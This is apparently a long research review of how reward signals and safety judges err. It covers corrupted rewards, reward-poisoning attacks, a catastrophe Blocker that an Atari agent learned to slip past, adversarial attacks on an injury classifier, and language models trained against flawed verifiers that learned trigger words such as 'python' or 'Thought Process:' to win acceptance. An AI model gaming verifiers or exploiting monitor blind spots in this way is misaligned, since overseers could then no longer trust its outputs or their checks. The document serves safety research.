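Now suppose that only underrating is possible. An agent that maximises observed reward then loses at most 0.02 per step. In an easy world with 100 risky states, the three best have true rewards of at least 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98. Corruption can affect only two of them, so at least one state has an observed reward of 0.98 or more. No state's true reward is below its observed reward, so the agent's choice has a true reward of at least 0.98. In general, the loss per step is at most q divided by the number of risky states.

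In this model, therefore, missed catastrophes cause nearly all the damage. False alarms do little harm only because the agent has many other good states to choose from. If only one state had any value and the judge reported it as 0, that one false alarm would lose the agent all the reward it could have earned. Everitt and colleagues assumed that good states are plentiful partly to exclude this case.

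### Why more visits don't expose the error

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-observing". Whatever distorts the observed reward is present at every visit, so the agent gets the same wrong number however often it returns to the shower. The sensor works outside the shower, but there it measures only the rewards of the other rooms.

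Their smallest example has two states with true rewards of 0 or 1, at most one of which is corrupt. The agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. This rules out only one possibility, that the first is worth 1 and the second 0, because that would take two errors. The second state may still be worthless. If the agent could see both rewards from each state, and both views showed 0 and 1, it could be certain of them, since a different truth would require both views to be corrupt. (The general rule, which needs more than 2q such vantage points, belongs with the use of several judges.)

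A judge has the same weakness if each verdict depends only on the history it is judging. For example, a reviewer who reads a log from a broken sensor can't recover what the sensor failed to record.

Monitored Markov decision processes are a related problem in which the agent cannot always see its reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem unsolvable if no policy is best for every reward function that fits the agent's observations, and "hopeless" if every policy is best for at least one such function. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a worst-case standard of optimality for rewards that may never be visible. The agent in these models knows when a reward is missing, but an agent with corrupted rewards cannot tell from a reward alone whether it is corrupt.

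### Spiky corruption

Even without a second view of a state, an agent can detect errors if it knows how the rewards of different states are related. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that similar states have similar true rewards and that corrupt rewards stick out. Designers supply a distance d(x, y) between any two states, and the true rewards must satisfy

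|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

The observed rewards may violate this rule. Each corrupt state, compared only with the uncorrupted states, must violate it more than any uncorrupted state does when compared with all states. One way to measure how much a state violates the rule is to count its violations.

Such a rule can exclude world 2. Suppose the 100 states lie on a line in order of observed reward, with neighbours 0.01 apart. If the top state's true reward were 0.01, it would differ by 0.98 from the reward of the state next to it, far more than the rule allows, so the observed reward of 1.00 must be right.

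The detection algorithm is short:

1. Sort the states by their number of violations, highest first.
2. Take the next state. If it conflicts with any state not yet marked, mark it as corrupt and repeat this step.
3. Stop at the first state that has no such conflict.

Mancuso and colleagues prove that this marks exactly the corrupt states. The agent then replaces the reward of each marked state x with the lowest value consistent with the rewards of the unmarked states, which is the largest value of R(y) − d(x, y) over all unmarked states y. If some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state, training on these cautious rewards gives a policy with no regret.

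The first experiment used a small grid where the goal was worth 10 and two other corners showed 11 but were worth 6. One step could change the true reward by at most 1, so a corner showing 11 next to squares showing 7 and 6 differed from them by more than true rewards could. A standard learner went to a corrupt corner and earned a true reward of 48 per episode. With the detection algorithm it earned 64, as much as a learner that saw the true rewards, but it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes. The method also reached 64 on a second grid, where the best route passed through corrupt squares and the no-regret guarantee didn't apply.

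Catastrophes fit these assumptions poorly. A car that stops a centimetre short of a child and one that stops a centimetre too late have nearly identical histories but very different true rewards. The distance between the two histories must therefore be large, and a designer who can supply such a distance has already done much of the work of separating catastrophes from safe outcomes, which is the judge's task. Mancuso and colleagues recommend that future work prioritize learning the distance from data.

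A judge's blind spot isn't spiky either. Suppose the judge accepts ten similar catastrophic histories and correctly flags an eleventh that closely resembles them. The flagged history conflicts with all ten, while each of the ten conflicts only with the flagged one. The algorithm therefore marks the only correct verdict as corrupt, finds no further conflicts among these histories, and replaces the flag with a reward almost as high as those of the missed catastrophes. Mohammadi's support-desk judge showed a similar pattern, reliably catching only one of the four invented promises.

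### Corruption with a budget

Another line of theory limits the total amount of corruption instead of the number of corrupt states. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies a learner that repeatedly picks one of N options, each described by n features. An adversary sees each choice and may then alter the observed reward, but the alterations over all T rounds must add up to at most a known budget B. The paper's algorithm has a regret of about

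√(nT ln N) + nB,

ignoring constants and some logarithms, and no algorithm can avoid a term of order nB. With 10 features, 100 options, a million rounds and a budget of 100, this comes to about 7,800, or 0.008 per round. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) describes similar work on Markov decision processes, with separate budgets for corrupted losses and corrupted transitions.

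These guarantees suit a judge that malfunctions for a while and then recovers, because repeated errors soon exhaust any useful budget. In world 2, the favourite's observed reward is 0.99 too high on every visit, so a million visits use up 990,000 units of the budget. The bound then exceeds the total reward available, so it guarantees nothing.

Even a small amount of corruption can do great harm if an attacker chooses where to apply it. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who wants a learner to adopt a particular target policy. The attacker leaves the rewards of that policy alone and makes the alternatives look worse. The learner soon comes to favor the target policy and tries the alternatives less and less often, so the attacker rarely has to intervene. If the learner departs from the target in 1,000 of a million episodes, the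 attacker has to falsify rewards in at most 0.1% of episodes.

False alarms alone can therefore steer an agent towards a dangerous policy, although two underrated states cause a loss of at most 0.02 per step in the easy world above. The attacker can underrate any number of states, and only those that the agent visits count against the attacker. A judge with the same pattern of false alarms would look 99.9% accurate on the agent's histories if it judged everything else correctly.

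The attack isn't always possible. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear processes, where rewards in different states depend on shared parameters, so lowering the reward of an alternative may also change the reward of the target. They prove that the attack can succeed with little corruption exactly when the attacker can make every alternative worse by some margin without changing the target's rewards. They tested this condition on learned linear models of three simulated control tasks. The attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of the environments classed as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those classed as robust. The original tasks aren't linear, so the theory doesn't guarantee that they behave like the models.

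### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) drops the assumption that an agent can always leave a bad state and learn from its mistakes. Like Plaut and colleagues' earlier work, it requires the total regret to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. Total regret can't fall during an episode, so the designers fix the number of steps in advance and choose the algorithm's settings to suit it. The paper also points out that in the real world nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one has happened, so an observed reward reveals the danger too late to avoid it.

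*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* studies an agent that can make irreversible mistakes but can hand decisions to an advisor. The advisor must never take a catastrophic action and must have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one, except in corrupt states, where neither the advisor nor the reward is reliable. A follow-up, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, divides the states into safe, dangerous and corrupt. Under certain limiting conditions, the agent averts the catastrophe with probability close to 1, even though the advisor alone would almost certainly fail.

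The agent can do this because, before it reaches a corrupt state, the advisor gives it information that the rewards don't contain. The advisor may be slow or far from optimal, but it must never make the one kind of mistake that a judge makes when it misses a catastrophe.

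## Two experiments with human judges of catastrophe

In a proof, we can easily assume that an advisor never makes a catastrophic mistake. Two experiments, from 2017 and 2022, tested how close people can come to that. In both, people labelled examples as catastrophic or acceptable, and a classifier learned to imitate them and then guarded a system that runs too fast for people to watch. The software is old, so the exact error rates are out of date, but newer classifiers face the same trade-off between missed catastrophes and false alarms.

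### A person between the agent and the game

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained agents to play three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the game in slow motion and blocked any catastrophic action before it happened. A safe action took its place, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, on the person's decisions. The Blocker took over from the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

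No outcome in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they picked one in each game to count as a catastrophe:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

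Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. All three catastrophes are easy to judge, because changing the action at the last moment averts them. Losing a point in Pong would be much harder to prevent, since the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

A comparison agent that received large penalties for catastrophes but was never blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. Attempts at catastrophic actions stopped completely only when Saunders and colleagues switched off both further learning and random choice. An agent that has passed the hardening loop could therefore become dangerous again if it keeps learning.

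To avoid misses, Saunders and colleagues started with a very low threshold for blocking, which caused many false alarms, and raised it until the agent could learn the game. A false alarm did little harm because the agent just took a different action. When an action was blocked in Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the Blocker always allowed the action it scored as least dangerous. This rule prevents the deadlock described earlier, in which false alarms rule out every action, but it allows a deadly action if every action is deadly.

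### How the agent got past the Blocker

Road Runner has a flaw that rewards dying. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. If the Blocker misses a death, the agent can therefore exploit that error.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths very low for most of the training. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote, the character that chases it. This position looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Testing the Blocker on the agent's earlier behaviour would not have revealed this failure.

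Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames in the Blocker's training set and found mistakes in the human labels, even though the judges were two of the experiment's designers and used a simple definition of catastrophe. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

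In Pong, by contrast, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe even when the agent had learned to seek them out. The Pong catastrophe is always the same event in the same part of the screen, whereas in Road Runner the agent can die in many ways.

### Fewer catastrophes to learn from

A classifier needs examples of catastrophes, and an agent that is learning to avoid them supplies fewer and fewer. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as

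time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, which comes to about 4.4 hours of labeling. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the agent had been this careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of labeling.

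The problem was subtler in Space Invaders. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and didn't go near the other two for many episodes. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need 70 hours of labeling to collect examples at all three barriers. They instead started some episodes in the middle or on the right, a simple form of Carey's idea of sampling where catastrophes are likely.

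### A filter for story completions

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a catastrophe that no simple program can recognise. They worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, on a project Christiano had proposed. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, called the completion. The completion was catastrophic if it introduced a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut to a person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed.

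A smaller model scored each completion for the probability of injury. If the score was above a threshold, the filter rejected the completion and the language model wrote another, up to 100 times.

More than 100 people labelled the data, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. They could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" when asked whether the completion contained an injury, and "Unsure" counted as injurious in training. Most training examples had only one label. When labels conflicted, a staff member's label took priority, followed by the most common answer, and ties went to the more injurious answer.

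In the test sets, two people labelled each snippet (the three sentences plus the completion), and a third settled disagreements. The first two disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones, which people had written to get past the classifier.

Ziegler and colleagues used these adversarial snippets in a version of the hardening loop that trains the classifier instead of an agent. Contractors searched for injurious snippets that the classifier accepted, and the team retrained it on them. In later searches, contractors used a tool that suggested word changes to lower the classifier's score. After this training, the time contractors took to find a new miss rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

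The training made misses harder to find but didn't eliminate them. After trying for about an hour with the tool, one researcher found a completion in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly.

### Paying for fewer misses with false alarms

The filter's threshold was close to 0.002, so it rejected any completion that the classifier gave more than about a one-in-500 chance of being injurious. Ziegler and colleagues picked the lowest threshold that hardly affected quality. They asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered completions, and required the filtered ones to win at least 48% of comparisons, with 95% confidence, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

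At its chosen threshold, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious test snippets and flagged 24.5% of harmless ones. Quality was 49.4%. Each false alarm only meant that the language model had to write another sentence. The filter rejected 50% to 60% of the completions proposed during redrawing, so an accepted sentence took about two to two and a half attempts on average.

A short calculation shows why this was a good trade. If a share π of the completions for some prompt are injurious, the injurious share of accepted completions is

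πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

When injuries are rare, this is close to πm/(1 − f). Raising f from 0 to 25% increases it by a third if m stays the same. The lower threshold therefore improves safety if it cuts the miss rate by more than a quarter.

Redrawing also has a less obvious drawback, which Ziegler explained in his interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Some prompts lead to injuries in most completions, and each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to miss one. With m = 0.001 and f = 0.25, a prompt with π = 0.024 produces an injurious output about 0.003% of the time. For a prompt set in the middle of a battle, with π = 0.9, the rate is 1.2%. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this effect and estimated that about 2 in 100,000 filtered outputs were injurious, compared with about 2.4% of unfiltered ones.

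False alarms would matter more if good outputs were scarce. A story can continue in many ways that are about equally good, but Filan pointed out that winning at Go requires choosing from a much narrower set of moves. Ziegler agreed, and expected such a conservative threshold to do more harm in tasks like that, such as writing a story with a particular outcome.

The classifier also gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same text, so another attempt helps only if it produces different text. If a question has one correct answer and the classifier flags it, more attempts won't help. They may also fail if false alarms cluster on certain prompts. If the classifier rejects 99% of completions for a scene in an operating theatre, for example, there is a 37% chance that all 100 attempts fail.

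### What two misses in 2,447 can show

The measured miss rate is 2/2,447, or 0.08%. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which two or fewer misses would have a probability of only 2.5%. When misses are this rare, their number closely follows a Poisson distribution, so the expected number λ at the upper end solves

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025.

This gives λ = 7.22 and a miss rate of 0.30%. A similar calculation gives λ = 0.24 and a rate of 0.01% for the lower end. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 340.

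The test was too small to show whether adversarial training helped on ordinary text. The classifier without adversarial training also missed two snippets, and an intermediate version missed three. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 0.01%, a classifier would have to catch all of about 30,000 injurious snippets. At the rate of injuries in this test set, people would have to label about 1.2 million snippets, twice each, to find that many.

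The calculation also assumes that the labels are right. If both labellers overlook an injury and the classifier accepts the snippet, the test counts this as a correct answer. If people overlook one injury in a thousand, that adds two or three hidden misses, at least as many as the test recorded.

The labellers disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 snippets, which gives a rough idea of how many injuries both might have overlooked. If the labellers erred independently, every disagreement concerned a real injury, and the third person always decided correctly, then each labeller would have overlooked about 9% of injuries, and both would have overlooked the same 19 or so. If the classifier accepted all 19, its true miss rate would be about 0.85%, ten times the measured rate. If mistakes were instead equally likely on every snippet, both labellers would be wrong on the same snippet less than once on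 average. But people may tend to overlook the same injuries, in which case both labellers could have missed more than 19.

Disputable labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. One of the final classifier's two misses was the line "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which may refer to an injury, an illness or a hangover. The other mentioned a character's past life, which technically implies that someone died. The four classifiers tested missed four different snippets between them, and Ziegler and colleagues called only one of these snippets clearly injurious. The final classifier caught that one. If its two disputable misses don't count, it missed nothing, and the upper end of the interval falls from 0.30% to 0.15%.

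Part of the ambiguity came from a mix-up with a contractor, which left the test labellers without the "Unsure" option. But Ziegler also thought the definition of injury was too broad for testing. He told Filan he would rather test against a narrow definition of catastrophe and train against a wider one, to leave a safety margin. Counting "Unsure" as injurious in training leaves a similar margin, because it leads to more false alarms but fewer misses.

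Even perfect labels would only give the filter's miss rate on ordinary completions. Ziegler and colleagues didn't train the language model against the filter, so training didn't push it toward the filter's misses the way it pushed the Road Runner agent toward the Blocker's.

### Error rates measured since 2025

AI companies now use classifiers to screen conversations for harmful content. A false alarm on a user's request is a bigger problem than one on a story completion, because the system can't draw another request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an earlier system that refused 0.38% of real traffic, which was enough to limit its use, and a newer one that refuses 0.05%. If nearly all traffic is harmless, these figures are close to false-alarm rates, and the story filter's rate was more than 60 times the 0.38% figure.

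Three sources allow a comparison of both error rates. In August 2025, Anthropic published test results for a classifier that looks for conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested classifiers on requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, included borderline requests:

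| Classifier | Test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | Invented prompts | 5.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | Clear-cut requests | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | Requests including borderline ones | About 14% | 29.3% |
| Iris Content Guard, low threshold | Requests including borderline ones | 11.4% | At most 10% |
| Iris Content Guard, higher threshold | Requests including borderline ones | 21.4% | At most 5% |

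(The 14% follows from the overall score and false-alarm count that Ovalle and colleagues give.) The two results for Qwen3Guard show how much its measured performance depends on the test. When its threshold was set to keep false alarms to 5% on the harder set, it missed 57% of harmful requests. Anthropic's classifier also raised false alarms once it was in use, on conversations about news from the Middle East. A classifier can raise few false alarms and still miss many harmful items. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the classifiers Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models did, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

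Disputed labels affect these tests much more than they affected the tests of the story filter. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models compare the labels in public test sets with the company's own content policy. The original label conflicted with both models' assessments for 16% of requests. Most of these requests were labelled harmful but allowed by the policy, and this group made up 31% of all requests labelled harmful. A classifier that followed the policy perfectly would therefore appear to miss nearly a third of harmful requests if it were scored against the original labels.

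## Language models trained against verifiers that err

Ziegler and colleagues only filtered their model's output, but AI developers now routinely train language models on the verdicts of automatic verifiers, and several groups have studied what happens when those verdicts are wrong. Their experiments are the best current evidence on what training does to a judge's mistakes, because researchers can put known errors into a verifier, compare its verdicts with the truth, and track how a model responds over a hundred thousand answers or more.

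The experiments concern wrong answers to arithmetic, mathematics and coding problems, not catastrophes, so here m is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts and f is the share of correct answers it rejects. The direction training pushes a model should carry over to catastrophes, because the algorithm uses only the verifier's verdicts. The accuracy figures don't carry over, because a model that is right 85% of the time counts as a success in these experiments, and wrong answers are common enough to learn from.

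### Training on pass or fail

The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each answer it rejects.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
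4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Why random errors scale the signal by J

With random errors, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − f and a wrong answer earns m. The difference is

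(1 − f) − m = J.

With a perfect verifier, the difference is 1, and random errors multiply it by J. The model can learn only from this difference, because subtracting the group's average removes whatever all the answers have in common.

Rad and colleagues also account for the division by the standard deviation. If the model answers a problem wrongly with probability p, the verifier accepts a share

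q = (1 − p)(1 − f) + pm

of its answers. The standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)), and the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. In the simplest version of their model, p then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps. Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and accuracy collapses. Rad and colleagues call the positive case "rate, not fate", because noise slows learning without changing where it ends.

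The slowdown gets worse as the model improves. If m = f = 0.25, then J = 0.5, and when the model is wrong half the time, the signal is half as strong as with a perfect verifier. Once the model is wrong only 1% of the time, the signal is about a ninth as strong as with a perfect verifier, because nearly all the rejections are false alarms.

False alarms greatly increase the training needed to make catastrophes very rare. If the verifier raises any false alarms, the error rate p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, so reaching one in a million takes about 10,000 times as many steps as reaching 1%. Without false alarms, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t², and it takes about 100 times as many.

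Noise can also change where training ends up. Some developers penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that the penalty and the reward then balance at some error rate above zero. With a weaker signal, they balance closer to where the model started, and more training doesn't help.

### A test of the prediction

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. They ran each program against a set of tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. After 1,410 steps it solved:

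| Miss rate m | False-alarm rate f | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction each time. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with the clean one. Gupta and Joshi cite an exception from Lv and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, although J was still positive at 0.4.

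### Which error costs more

At J = 0.3, accuracy was lower when the verifier accepted wrong answers (14.6%) than when it rejected correct ones (16.0%), a gap of only about eight problems out of 594. Rad and colleagues link the gap to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their own formulas favour accepting wrong answers over rejecting correct ones at that stage.

The formula for J/σ gives a better explanation. At the language model's starting accuracy, the signal is about 2.3 times as strong with m = 0.7 and no false alarms as with f = 0.7 and no misses. When most answers are wrong, accepting many of them at random adds much more variation to the rewards than rejecting some of the few correct ones. The comparison reverses once the language model is right more than half the time. So even in this model, which error does more harm depends on how good the learner already is.

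Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested 25 combinations of the two error rates, each between 5% and 50%, on a coding task. The best score in a run was 0.896 with f = 0.5 and m = 0.05, and 0.878 with the rates swapped, which suggests that misses are worse. But the best score was 0.860 with f = 0.5 and m = 0.15, and 0.886 with those rates swapped, which suggests the opposite.

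The design could not have revealed a preference. For each group of answers to a problem, one random draw decided whether all passes became fails, and another decided whether all fails became passes:

- With probability (1 − f)(1 − m), neither happened and the model learned as usual.
- With probability fm, both happened and the model learned the reverse.
- Otherwise every answer got the same reward and the model learned nothing.

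The average signal is (1 − f)(1 − m) − fm, which equals J. Swapping f and m leaves all three probabilities unchanged, so the differences between swapped settings are almost entirely due to chance, and nearly every setting had only one run. As Plesner and colleagues conclude, the sweep establishes no general preference between the two errors.

Their main experiment flipped all the verdicts in a group at once, with a single probability. The final score stayed within about one point of the clean run's 0.890 at flip rates up to 20%, though the uncertainty at 20% allows a loss of nearly three points. It was two points lower than the clean run at 30% and eight points lower at 40%. At 50%, where J is zero, scores varied widely between runs and averaged 0.355, below the model's starting score of 0.487.

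Two verifiers with the same J can lead to different training results. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of answers in whole groups, the final score was 0.883. When they flipped the same share one by one, it was 0.863, though that figure comes from only two runs. Flipping a whole group reverses every comparison within it but leaves the other groups intact, whereas single flips disrupt comparisons in many groups.

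### A word that wins acceptance

All of these errors were random, so the model had no way to cause them. Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with errors that a model can learn to cause. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a computer can check exactly. They trained two models for up to 500 steps, with 256 answers per step, and then measured how often a single attempt was correct:

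| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
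| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random misses hurt Qwen slightly more than random false alarms did, but false alarms were clearly worse for OLMo. This is further reason to doubt that either kind of random error is generally worse. The difference is clear for systematic errors, because the model can learn to avoid systematic false alarms, while training rewards it for bad outputs that the verifier systematically misses.

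This avoidance happened even when a verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so that f started close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which fooled the language detector. Both then learned to do the sums, but later than usual.

The two trigger words had different effects because each led the model to a different style of answer. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then mostly solved the problem properly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, the verifier accepted nearly everything, the advantages vanished, and accuracy stopped at 64.3%. With "python", the model wrote something like a program and then made up the program's output. Training rewarded this style whether or not the number was right, and the model lost the arithmetic ability it had.

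Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They take the answers that contain the trigger, work out the advantage each would have had with a perfect verifier, and average the results. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others. They then trained OLMo separately on 51 different three-word triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

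| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Triggers that went with good answers led to plateaus. Among triggers that went with bad answers, common ones led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear before the model could exploit them. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over.

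J measured before training does not predict this. Even if every answer containing "reason step by" was wrong at the start, m was at most about 0.15. With no false alarms, J was therefore at least about 0.85, yet the outcome was as bad as with a negative J.

A model can do worse when its verifier makes fewer errors. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value. When they changed it to accept wrong answers on only one side, it made fewer mistakes but the models did worse, apparently because the remaining errors led them to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

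### When the trigger fails half the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the triggers unreliable. When including "python" got an answer accepted 80% of the time, training was much slower, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, started to recover after about 100 steps, and settled below the clean level. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word at all, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

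J helps to explain this if we calculate it only for answers that contain the trigger. The verifier accepts all the correct ones and a share w of the wrong ones, so J is 1 − w. At w = 1, J is zero, and a model that always uses the trigger gets the same reward whether or not its sum is right. At w = 0.5, J is 0.5, so correct answers still get more reward on average than wrong ones, with or without the trigger. J averaged over all answers can be positive even when it is zero for answers that contain the trigger.

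A blind spot is the case w = 1. The result therefore suggests that a judge doesn't have to catch every instance of a catastrophe to stop training from reinforcing it. But catching 50% was enough here because the model could find correct answers, and these earned twice as much reward. If the catastrophic behaviour succeeds where the safe one mostly fails, it may still earn more reward even when the judge catches half of its instances.

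Egashira and colleagues found the same plateaus and collapses with three random seeds and with a model of 32 billion parameters. The pattern appears only if the model sometimes produces the trigger. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the flaw had no effect on it.

Although nobody deliberately builds a verifier that accepts "python", real judges have similar flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language model judge that too readily accepted openings that sound like reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the judge had accepted empty answers.

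### Calling in a trusted judge

If a perfect verifier exists but is expensive, designers could use it on only some training steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the flawed verifier and a perfect one. For the errors that caused plateaus, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the "python" error, one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took a perfect verifier on every second step. In a run of 500 steps with 256 answers each, that raises the number of answers the perfect verifier must check from 12,800 to 64,000.

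In most cases the model kept using the trigger even when its accuracy recovered. It learned to include the trigger in correct answers, and the flawed verifier's miss rate still rose to 1. By then the flawed verifier accepted every answer, so the model learned nothing from the steps that used it, and all the useful learning came from steps that used the perfect verifier.

Human reviewers could fill the same role for catastrophes, but 64,000 careful verdicts is a large number for a task as simple as adding decimals. The surviving trigger is also a worry, because if a designer later used the flawed judge to monitor the trained model, the judge would accept every history, safe or catastrophic.

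### Errors that follow the model's own mistakes

A verifier can also err because its answer key is wrong. It then rejects the correct answer, which is a false alarm, and accepts one particular wrong answer, which is a miss. Earlier work had reported that models learn surprisingly well when the wrong keys are their own mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong keys in that data were correct, and removed them.

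After training with every remaining answer key wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics tests than after training on correct keys. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With 10% of the keys wrong, scores were 1.5 points lower on average. Average reward during training was a misleading measure of data quality. It was about two and a half times as high with wrong keys as with correct ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers.

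With half of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang gave the true error rates to a method that corrects for random errors (see "Verdicts flipped at random"), but it did no better overall than making no correction. Such methods assume that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, whereas this verifier accepted exactly the wrong answers that the model favoured.

Human errors in training data have similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from a widely used set of database questions and corrected 372. Five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than on the originals.

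### Mistakes that many problems share

When every key is wrong, f is 1 and J is −m, so the rule for random errors predicts collapse. Zhu and Kang instead found that the model gained about as much as it could from learning the answer format. One "python" flaw did far more damage even though its J was much better, probably because "python" earns the reward on every problem, while each wrong key rewards a different answer.

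Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this idea with 64 multiplication problems and a network small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one of the 99 wrong ones. They varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, so the fraction of possible wrong answers that the verifier accepted never changed.

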